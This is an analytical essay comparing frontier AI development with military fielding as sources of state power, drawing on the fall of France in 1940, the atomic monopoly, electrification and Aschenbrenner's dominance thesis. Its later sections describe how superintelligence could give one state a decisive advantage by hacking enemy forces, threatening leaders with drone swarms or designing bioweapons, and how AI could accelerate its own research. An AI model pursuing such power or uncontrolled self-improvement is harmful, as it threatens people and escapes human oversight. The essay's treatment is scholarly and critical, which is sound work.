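# Does AI power come from armed forces or from frontier developers and their chips?

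## Two answers to where AI gives a state power

Governments now treat artificial intelligence as a source of national power and compete over it in two areas. Armed forces are trying to use AI in weapons, planning and daily routines. A small group of companies, most of them American or Chinese, is building the most capable general AI systems in data centres full of specialised chips. The two efforts overlap, but a country can lead in one and lag in the other. Suppose one country has the best AI model in the world, and its rival has a model half a year older but uses it in every headquarters, drone unit and supply depot. Which is stronger? The answer matters for where a government should spend its money, how tightly it should control its AI companies, and which kind of competition is more dangerous.

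Openly available Chinese models trail the most advanced American ones by roughly half a year. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, put the gap at three to six months, which the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it closer to seven months. In the Cipher Brief article, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec warned that China also runs models it does not publish, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

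A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft software, summarise intelligence reports and plan deliveries. Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Training and using these models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Governments can count chips, license them and stop them at a border, but cannot easily do the same with ideas, so much of the contest between states is about compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, an interested party, forecast in September 2026 that the United States would account for 80 per cent of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

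Fielding means putting a system into regular use by military units, with the training, data and procedures it needs. A successful trial or a signed contract does not count as fielding.

### From a trained model to a military effect

A trained model is a very large file of numbers on a developer's servers. Much has to happen before it can, for example, read the night's intelligence reports for a staff officer and flag what matters.

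The military first needs a contract and a developer that permits the intended use. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American government networks, but according to The Cipher Brief, its talks with the Pentagon broke down when it refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The model must also run inside a classified network, since nobody may paste secret reports into a public chatbot. Troops near the front need a model that works offline, because an enemy will try to cut their connection. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build those models into weapons, sensors or field equipment. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which aims to develop AI that keeps working when communications fail, but the project is still in early development.

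Next, an official has to grant the system an "authorisation to operate", a formal decision to accept its security risks, before it goes onto a military network. Testers also have to check that it does the job. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, lists slow approvals and hoarded data among the choke points that have kept the American military from using AI at scale. The reports that our officer wants to give the model may belong to an office that does not share them, or that does not know exactly what it holds. Someone also has to connect the model to the staff's existing command software, which its builders did not design for this.

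People are the last part of the chain. Officers have to learn when to trust the model's output and who is responsible for a mistake. Doctrine, the set of principles by which a force fights, also has to change if the force is to benefit from the time saved. If a model finds targets in minutes but the meeting that approves them still takes place once a day, strikes will happen little sooner than before.

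Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security firm Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap "between prototype and trusted operational use". Nearly all the work of closing that gap is the same whether the model is the world's best or last year's, and opinions about AI and power begin to diverge at this point.

### The frontier view

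On the frontier view, power goes to whoever builds the most capable general AI first. Senior American officials stated this view strongly in the autumn of 2026. Bessent said on 8 September that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that the large US defence budget would fail to protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom President Trump chose in October to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Trump said on 4 December, at the site of a new Arizona factory of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, that "whoever wins SI wins" (RealClearPolitics, *Trump Warns*, 2026).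 According to the Russian outlet Вести.ru's *Трамп назвал самое мощное оружие современности*, he also told journalists that people talk about machine guns, but the most powerful weapon in the world today is the chip.

These remarks should not be relied on too heavily. Trump was speaking at a groundbreaking ceremony for a chip factory. Bessent, in The Straits Times's account, appeared to be answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Clayton spoke of being first without saying at what. The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Researchers use it for AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, while the Trump administration has since September 2026 used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. "Whoever wins SI wins" could therefore be a claim about today's AI industry or about a machine that nobody has yet built, and evidence for one claim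 would do little to support the other.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) draws on the writings of proponents to reconstruct the argument that the slogans lack, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine holds that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, a small lead keeps growing, because the better model builds its successor faster. The leader then uses its models to design weapons and defences, and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, who can neither resist nor catch up. If this is right, the condition of a rival's drone units hardly matters.

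A milder version does not require such a runaway. A general model improves many activities at once, from code to intelligence work, and a state with more compute can run more copies of it. A lead also gives a state influence before any fighting. Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could have useful talks on AI with Beijing "because we are in the lead". In November he separated the AI race from military use of AI, saying the understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

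### The fielding view

The fielding view holds that power goes to whoever puts adequate AI into military use fastest and best. Once models are "good enough", Estes argues in The Cipher Brief, "the advantage shifts from model quality to speed of deployment", and to operational data, links with command systems and willingness to use AI in real work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the Pentagon's January strategy as based on a single premise, that "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins". It also sees China's military AI effort as a contest in adoption more than in technology. The fielding view therefore has support in the same administration whose Treasury Secretary thinks that nothing else would matter. Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy as head of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), declared in it that the risks of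 moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly.

The Cipher Brief goes further and calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, since armed forces need years to absorb AI. As it stands this does not follow. If both sides need three years to field a model, the side that gets the model six months earlier also fields it six months earlier. What matters is the difference between the two sides' speeds. Let the leader get a model of a given quality *L* months before its rival, and let the two forces take *d₁* and *d₂* months to field it. The rival has the capability in its units first whenever

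*d₁* − *d₂* > *L*.

If a state has a six-month lead in AI models but takes 36 months to field one, a rival that takes 24 months will get an equivalent model to its units first, in month 30 rather than month 36. The fielding view therefore requires only that one army be slower than the other by more than the gap between their models. Whether that is true of the United States and China is an empirical question.

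A defender of the frontier view could reply to the inequality in three ways. The first is that *L* does not stay at six months, because AI that speeds up AI research makes the gap grow. The second is that some kinds of power don't depend on the armed forces, so *d₁* drops out. An attack on a rival's computer networks, for example, may need a very good model and very few soldiers. The third is that an older model may be "good enough" for some tasks, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images, but fail at others, such as finding a flaw that nobody has found before. No amount of training or doctrine would make up for that failure.

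Estes's harsher objection to relying on frontier models is that they may be the wrong tool. He says general commercial AI suits broad productivity, whereas war brings incomplete data, deception and broken communications, and he wants systems built for those conditions from the start. One case from 2026 weighs against the strong form of this objection. Johannes Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), written for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how American planners selected over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February with the help of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. But Claude was running inside Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, on top of data software from Palantir. The episode supports the frontier view because a frontier model was used in a war, and the fielding view because the model would have had nothing to work on without those systems.

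Strategies that focus on frontier AI tend to neglect how the technology becomes usable military capability. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate among Harvard students in which critics objected that American policy assumes technological leadership automatically becomes military advantage. The other team replied that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk of all and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. This does not answer the objection, because even if inferiority would be a disaster, a state still needs a way to turn superiority into something a commander can use.

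Fielding AI quickly also carries risks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that forced data sharing gives spies and hackers more to attack, and that rushing to install each new model within thirty days of its release deepens dependence on a few developers. A force that could meet the thirty-day target would have done the slow work once, and could then swap in each better model almost as soon as it appeared. A lead at the frontier would help such a force a great deal, and much more than it would help a force that restarts the paperwork for each model.

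### Power through the whole economy

A third position is that a state gains power from AI as the technology spreads through its factories, offices, hospitals and universities and raises output, which pays for everything else, including the armed forces. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding holds this position, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes a similar view. Like the fielding view, this position holds that use matters more than invention, but it emphasizes civilian use and expects the gains to take decades.

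One figure in The Cipher Brief makes the position look uncomfortable for Washington. Stanford University's AI Index of April 2026 ranked the United States, which has the leading models, only 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 per cent, against 61 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. But few people expect Singapore to overtake the United States as a power. An adoption rate is a poor measure of power without the size of the economy and what people use the tools for, and this one does not cover military use.

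Amadori and colleagues describe a similar outlook, which they call the "replacement doctrine". It holds that AI will take over many human tasks, more cheaply and at greater scale, without producing a weapon that lets one state prevail over all others. The third position is a claim about where power comes from rather than a forecast about AI, but it depends on something like this forecast. If one developer's model could disarm a rival within a few years, everyone else would grow richer too slowly for it to matter.

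The right answer may also differ from country to country. Späth argues that there are two contests. For the United States and China, the race is "first-past-the-post", and frontier models, compute and talent are key to winning. Every other state can get AI that is sufficient for its purposes without building frontier models, because open models, which anyone can download, have kept closing the gap within months. Späth calls this the rubber-band dynamic, but it is in tension with his account of the first contest. If open models help other states catch up, they help China too, and the winner's advantage would have to come from something else, such as the chips needed to run models in bulk.

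Späth expects the outcome to depend on whether developers can stop others from copying their models cheaply. One way to copy a model is distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September 2026 American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American frontier models since at least late 2024. If the accusation is true, the leader's own customers can acquire part of *L*.

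### Three questions for every case

Each side can explain almost any single event, so arguments at this level can go on for a long time. Three questions make such explanations harder: what was scarce, how long did it take to turn the technology into power, and who controlled it?

A state gains a military advantage from having something its opponent cannot get. In 1940 Germany's opponents also had good tanks, but they lacked Germany's way of using them. In 1945 the scarce thing was the atomic bomb itself. With AI it might be the model, the chips, the battlefield data, or what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, a military's ability to pay for an innovation and reorganise itself around it.

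The time that conversion takes, *d* in the inequality above, means little unless it is compared with the length of the lead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests measures that would show this time, such as how long a system takes to reach first operational use, how long the system takes to update, and how many other units copy it. Counting pilot projects would not show how long conversion takes.

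Control matters because a state can only use technology that it can command, buy or seize. Unlike the atomic bomb, the frontier models of 2026 belong to private companies, which have foreign customers, usage rules and lawyers who can contest government demands. If a government cannot get the technology on its own terms, its country's lead in AI may add little to the state's power, and the case for the state directing or owning the developer becomes stronger.

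In each of the ten cases below, either the frontier and fielding views point to different winners, or a government had to act on one view and give up something the other favored. The list includes the tank and the atomic bomb because we know how those contests ended. The rest, nearly all from 2022 to 2026, involve choices that governments are making now.

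## German armour in 1940 and the atomic bomb in 1945

People arguing about AI and power often cite two episodes from the Second World War. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks with fewer and mostly weaker tanks than its opponents had. In 1945 the United States used the atomic bomb, which no other country had. The fall of France seems to support the fielding view and the bomb the frontier view, though both cases are more complicated than the people who cite them tend to assume.

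### The fall of France

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,440 tanks. Counts of the French tanks there range from 3,400 to 4,100, and Britain brought several hundred more. German factories had not delivered enough of the newer Panzer III and Panzer IV, so the armoured divisions relied partly on the light Panzer II and the small Panzer I, which was armed only with machine guns. Germany had no match for the heavy French Char B1, and the SOMUA S35, a French cavalry tank, had better armour and a better gun than its foreign competitors. French tanks were on the whole slower and broke down more often. Even so, the historian Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, calls the idea that German technology won the campaign "a complete myth". The German army as a whole was not very modern, with about 120,000 vehicles to the French army's 300,000, and horses pulled most of its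 supplies.

The German advantage came from how crews and units worked together. Newer German tanks had a crew of five, so the commander could watch the battle, while the commander of a French tank also had to load the gun. German tanks carried radio receivers, so platoon leaders could direct them on the move. Most French tanks had no radio, and French infantry units passed orders by telephone or word of mouth. The Germans massed their tanks in ten armoured divisions, each with its own infantry, artillery and engineers (an arrangement called combined arms), while the French often scattered theirs in small groups to support infantry. Air force officers travelled with the German divisions and could bring bombers overhead within 45 to 75 minutes. When heavier French tanks appeared, the Germans could lure them onto anti-tank guns.

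For example, on 17 May Colonel Charles de Gaulle attacked the village of Montcornet with more than 200 tanks and drove the Germans off, but he had to retreat because he had no support and the German air force arrived. He left about a hundred vehicles behind or out of action.

Citino (2011), in *The War Hitler Won*, traces the German method to the Prussian "war of movement", which went back to the seventeenth century and relied on junior commanders who acted on their own judgement. In his account, the interwar German army stood out because it already had this method and was not looking for anything new. He calls the consensus that blitzkrieg was a doctrine invented between the wars "largely fictitious". The German army hardly used the word outside quotation marks, and the earliest printed use that he found, from October 1938, concerns French manoeuvres.

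Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, goes further and disputes that Germany was bound to win. Frieser considers both countries' military systems solid and both campaign plans sound. Citino credits him with showing how much chance affected both sides, and with moving the discussion from hardware to planning, command, logistics and information. The German high command repeatedly rejected the plan to send most of the armour through the Ardennes forest before Hitler adopted it in February 1940, and many German generals thought it irresponsible. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, received several warnings of an attack there and did little about them. However, Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* points out that the tank radios were a deliberate choice, ordered by the armoured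 commander Heinz Guderian.

So 1940 does support the fielding view, but with two difficulties. If Citino is right, Germany's advantage was partly a habit of command that took generations to form, and France could not have acquired it in the eight months between declaring war and being attacked. If Frieser is right, the campaign could have gone either way, so it is thin evidence for a general rule. The radios are the most encouraging part for a modern defence ministry, because France could have bought them.

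### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began under Army direction in 1942 and tested its first device on 16 July 1945. It cost about two billion dollars at 1940s prices and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Physicists in several countries understood the principle, but only the United States had the material. The programme to build the B-29, the bomber that dropped the bomb, cost about three billion dollars.

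American crews bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. These events seem to support the frontier view, because the war ended soon after two missions with a new weapon. But American bombers could by then fly over Japan almost unopposed, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender compared with the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August.

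The next four years are a better test, because the United States now faced a strong rival. According to later declassified figures, it had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Yet it failed to get Soviet agreement to its 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, and it could not stop Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States, still the only nuclear power, responded by supplying them by air for almost a year, until Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a signal, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

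The monopoly gave Washington little leverage because nine or thirteen bombs could not defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. Specialist teams needed days to assemble each one, and the air force had only a few dozen suitable bombers. Even a larger arsenal looked insufficient to American officers. In May 1949 a panel under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender by itself or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. It was also hard to believe that the United States would destroy cities over access to a road.

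A defender of the frontier view can answer that the bomb deterred the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters did not shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin did not use his larger army to take western Germany. This explanation is plausible, though nobody can prove it. But deterring an attack is a much smaller achievement than dictating terms, and only a state that can dictate terms has a decisive strategic advantage.

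The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed the design to Moscow, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The 49-month lead is *L* in the inequality introduced earlier, and the United States used nearly all of it on *d₁*, turning a working device into an arsenal that could do serious damage to a large country.

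Superintelligence might give its owner more power than the bomb gave Truman. Each bomb used up material that took a long time to make, whereas a developer can run a trained model on as many chips as it has. Because the bomb could only destroy, threats to use it over small matters weren't credible, but a model could act on any scale, from reading one official's mail to disabling a power grid. A model could also help design its successor, which a bomb could not. On the other hand, forcing a country to give in would probably still take weapons, factories or something that replaces them, and those take time to build. Meanwhile the rival would keep working, as Moscow did, and might have a spy in the project, as Moscow had in Klaus Fuchs. The bomb's history suggests that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would not be decisive, so anyone who expects otherwise has to argue from properties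 that AI has and the bomb lacked.

### What it costs to adopt an invention

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory helps to explain why the outcome depended on organisation in 1940 and on production in 1945. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018), how fast a military innovation spreads and how it affects the balance of power depend on the money and organisational change needed to adopt it.

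Financial intensity is how much an innovation costs. It is high when each unit is expensive and the technology has no civilian market to share the cost. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change. Horowitz expects more of it in armed forces that are young, spend a lot on research and define their main task broadly. An innovation requires a lot of it when it changes how a force understands its purpose or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

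His favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was the world's best user of battleships, and it saw carriers mainly as a way to get spotter planes into the air for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The two requirements sort innovations roughly as follows:

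| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Most major powers can afford it** | Searchlights after 1870: other armies and navies copied them quickly | Tank divisions linked by radio: France had the tanks but not the divisions to match Germany's |
| **Few can afford it** | The atomic bomb: it fitted into a bombing force that already existed | The carrier as a floating airfield: the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed |

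An established power is most likely to lose its place over an innovation like the tank, because money cannot make up for an unwillingness to change. France had won the previous war on land and trusted the method it had. Germany is a weaker fit for the theory. Its army was old and proud of its traditions, and according to Citino it used tanks well because they suited those traditions. Openness to change may matter less than whether an invention fits what a force already does.

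Only countries with enough money and industrial capacity could acquire the bomb. Using it required little military reorganisation at first, since a single specially trained air group flew both missions against Japan. But the theory is better at predicting who gets a weapon than what the weapon will achieve, and the Berlin blockade raised the second question.

Horowitz admits a risk of circularity in explanations based on military culture, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. The same risk applies to organisational capital. A government deciding about AI would need to predict which army lacks it, which is much harder than finding afterwards that the losers of 1940 did.

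### Electricity, a slower model

AI may be less like a tank or a bomb than like steam power, electricity or the computer, which economists call general-purpose technologies. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes these as technologies that keep improving, can be used almost everywhere, and have their full effect only when other things change to fit them. A factory owner who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory to suit. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on American manufacturing productivity did not come until the 1920s.

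Ding and Dafoe find the same delay in armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The Royal Navy had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Aircraft carried radios late in the First World War, to little effect, and Germany finished equipping its air force with them in 1938. Guderian's tanks also carried radios, so the campaign of 1940 was partly a late result of electrification. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, because senior officers saw it as a threat to a captain's authority at sea.

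Forecasters misjudged how electricity would change war. Many expected electric rays that would kill whole armies. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who played a leading part in electrifying his service, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity mostly gave armed forces better communication, along with searchlights, the firing of guns from a central point, and eventually radar.

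Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by its end. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges partly to cheap electricity, which enabled mass production. In the Second World War, American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany together. The German army that had beaten France was outside Moscow in December 1941, but it could not win quickly enough. In the long war that followed, its enemies' factory output mattered more than the skill of its armoured divisions.

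Ding and Dafoe draw from this history what they call the industrial dependency hypothesis, that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They support it by comparing Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country, and it was good at electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few trained people. At Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany took 100,000 Russian prisoners, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Ding and Dafoe argue that Russia's general backwardness was not the cause, because Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. The submarine comparison is weaker than it looks, since they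 also report that Russian submarines depended on Germany for their engines.

Ding and Dafoe forecast that if AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects could arrive as late as the 2050s. That date depends heavily on the starting point. Researchers were already building neural networks in the 1950s, and if one counts from then, most of the wait is over. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they can generalise only so far from a single case, and that the wait for a productivity boost may have become shorter over time. They were also writing before chatbots, when no model could draft a staff paper or write useful software. The use of Claude in planning strikes on Iran in 2026 does not refute them, however, because a technology can be in military use long before it has its largest effects. The Royal Navy, for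 example, had wireless on its ships fourteen years before it had even a patchy network.

Horowitz also compares AI to electricity but draws different conclusions. In one of his two scenarios, commercial AI spreads quickly to armed forces around the world and narrows the gap between strong and weak. In the other, the leaders pull further ahead because the important military uses come from military research, or because only the richest countries and companies can afford the computing. Ding and Dafoe doubt the first scenario, because buying one dynamo does not electrify an army. The disagreement is largely about what counts as having the technology. A country can download an open model in an afternoon, but by Ding and Dafoe's standard it has AI only when many of its units use it for many purposes.

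### Scarcity, copying and speed in AI

The bomb stayed rare because its ingredients were hard to get. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, says that the physics of fission has been textbook knowledge for nearly a century but only nine nations have ever built a nuclear weapon. The count should be ten, since South Africa built several and dismantled them, and some states that could build one have chosen not to. His main point still holds, which is that a government can deny another country enriched uranium but cannot stop ideas about AI from spreading abroad.

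Dotterrer estimates that open models lag the best by about three months, at the short end of others' estimates, and that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within a year. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, volunteers produced improved variants within weeks. DeepSeek built its R1 model, which rivalled the best American systems in January 2025, using only published techniques, many of them Western, and a limited supply of chips. Fuchs had to smuggle his secrets, but AI companies publish many of theirs. Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, though they have millions of ordinary buyers and uranium enrichment has very few. Dotterrer thinks governments cannot restrict chips the way they restrict uranium.

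He concludes that power will go to whoever has computing power where it is needed, people who can adapt models to military problems, and an organisation that moves fast. This is the fielding view again, and it relies heavily on the three-month figure. If a developer keeps its most dangerous models unpublished, others cannot download them, and the lag between published models is a poor measure of how far others trail that developer.

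Some uses of AI need as little reorganisation as the bomb did. Horowitz gives the example of software that tags objects in drone footage, the original purpose of Project Maven. It speeds up work that analysts already do and threatens nobody's career. Swarms of cheap drones that replace crewed aircraft are closer to the tank, because they would change which jobs lead to high command. Horowitz cites the X-47B as a case of an organisation resisting. This experimental drone could land on a carrier by itself, but the American military did not fund it further. A single army can therefore adopt one use of AI quickly and another slowly, so *d* varies with the use.

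Skilled people may be the hardest part to copy. In the 1890s Fiske complained that most of the American sailors and officers who mastered electricity left for civilian jobs. Dotterrer, a member of the first group of the US Army's AI Scholars, reports that officers in this programme do worse at promotion than the army at large, because they spend years on study and technical work instead of holding the posts that promotion boards look for. Private companies, meanwhile, offer engineers six- and seven-figure salaries. Ding and Dafoe recommend for such a case a broad base of ordinary AI engineers rather than a few star researchers, which is an unusual priority for a country racing to build the best model.

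### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

The nuclear comparison has nevertheless become the standard one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds it throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the media, including in calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, and argues that it is misdirecting policy. She finds it helpful in one respect, because in both cases one person holds an enormous responsibility. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a frontier developer alone can decide to release a model.

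Nuclear weapons and AI cause harm in different ways. A president launches a weapon at a target, whereas the damage from an AI product comes after a company releases it, from people who use it maliciously. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the analogy between the two, which holds that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. According to the Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg in *Късметът може да изчезне*, the essay also stresses that inspectors can track bomb materials while users can copy, move and adapt AI models, and that private companies dominate AI work. Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats, and a mindset of racing to a finished weapon works against that.

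The best reply accepts all of this and defends the comparison as a guide to how frightened rivals behave, even if it is a poor guide to how AI works. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, was not answering Gibbons, but used Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to examine why scientists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found reasons "eerily similar" to those that AI developers give today, and concludes that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will very probably build it. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, draws on Cold War game theory and thinks AI rivals resemble drivers in a game of Chicken, in which neither wants to swerve and a crash can happen without anyone choosing it. If these writers are right, a government that wants the time Gibbons asks for has to know why its competitors will not readily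 give it.

This is a fair defence, but it doesn't support the claim that the first to build superintelligence will win. We can learn from Rhodes's physicists why a race happens, but not what the winner gains. In the nuclear case, the winner had a four-year lead, held no more than thirteen bombs for the first half of it, and had to fly flour and coal into Berlin to break a blockade.

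## The argument that the first state with superintelligence would dominate the rest

Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the fullest case that superintelligence would give its owner the dominance that the atomic bomb did not. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI smarter than themselves. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Most of the argument is in two chapters, *From AGI to Superintelligence* and *The Free World Must Prevail*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI about as good as expert humans at mental work.

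Aschenbrenner expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the term, defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", which is far more than being the strongest state. The United States has the strongest armed forces in the world but cannot order Russia to disarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race needs a finishing line, and that without a decisive advantage it is hard to say what the line would be. Countries compete over economic output, for example, without any of them ever winning.

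### From a short lead to dominance

The argument starts with AI research because AI could take over that job before most others. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks up experiments, writes code and interprets results, all on a computer, so automating the job requires no robots. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available in 2027 could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers, soon at ten or more times human speed, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading company in 2024. He also estimated that better algorithms were making AI about three times more efficient each year. If automated researchers made ten years of that progress in one, AI would become about 100,000 times more efficient. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AI already as good as expert researchers.

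Such progress could be fast because it would not have to wait for factories to make more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes how better training methods and model designs could make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

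The leader would then turn its AI to weapons and industry. Situational Awareness forecasts a century of military progress in less than ten years, economic growth of tens of per cent a year, and robot factories that make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a ground war of 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much.

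In his account, nuclear weapons would not protect the rival. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, drones the size of mice would sabotage its warheads, and missile defences would stop whatever remained.

Aschenbrenner's chapters consider leads of different lengths. He writes that a couple of years would bring "complete dominance", but he finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" only if AI research speeds up very sharply. By his own numbers, the claim about months is harder to defend. If military technology advances ten times as fast as before, a state two to three years ahead has a lead worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace, as in the Gulf War. A state four months ahead has a lead worth a little over three years, and armies with equipment three years apart fight on roughly equal terms. For a lead of months he therefore relies on the first superintelligent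 systems, which might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms or design biological weapons before the leading state had deployed them widely.

Aschenbrenner also offers an explanation for why the atomic bomb did not give the United States dominance between 1945 and 1949. He describes the atomic bomb as a more efficient bombing campaign, and the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied its yield a thousandfold within seven years, as a weapon that could annihilate a country. He compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. But the United States did not dominate the Soviet Union, which already had atomic bombs, in the three years between the American hydrogen bomb test of November 1952 and the Soviet test of a similar design.

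### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

Aschenbrenner discusses several obstacles to runaway progress in AI research. He considers the shortage of chips for experiments the most important, since a million extra researchers would have to share them. He replies that automated researchers would make fewer mistakes, choose their experiments better and test more ideas at small scale, so they could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. He found an objection from his friend James Bradbury especially compelling. Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning add so little to progress at the leading companies, if extra research effort is worth so much. One likely reason is that academics have few chips, which would support the worry that a shortage of chips would limit automated researchers too.

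Partial automation is a simpler problem. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

With *s* at 70 per cent, research goes 3.3 times as fast. The tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner expects requires 90 per cent, and he concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be especially hard to automate.

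In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude leads. The share was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace. The formula may explain this, because with *s* at 26 per cent it gives a speed-up of only about 1.35, even if Claude's part takes no time. This estimate is rough, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Still, AI's share of research can rise steeply while the pace rises only modestly, and this will probably be the pattern for a while.

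Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted under human direction, advises planners to revise long timelines once AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. The formula gives a doubling at the same share. They think the companies are best placed to measure this, so outsiders depend on figures like Anthropic's. At the pace of February to August 2026, the index would pass one half within about a year.

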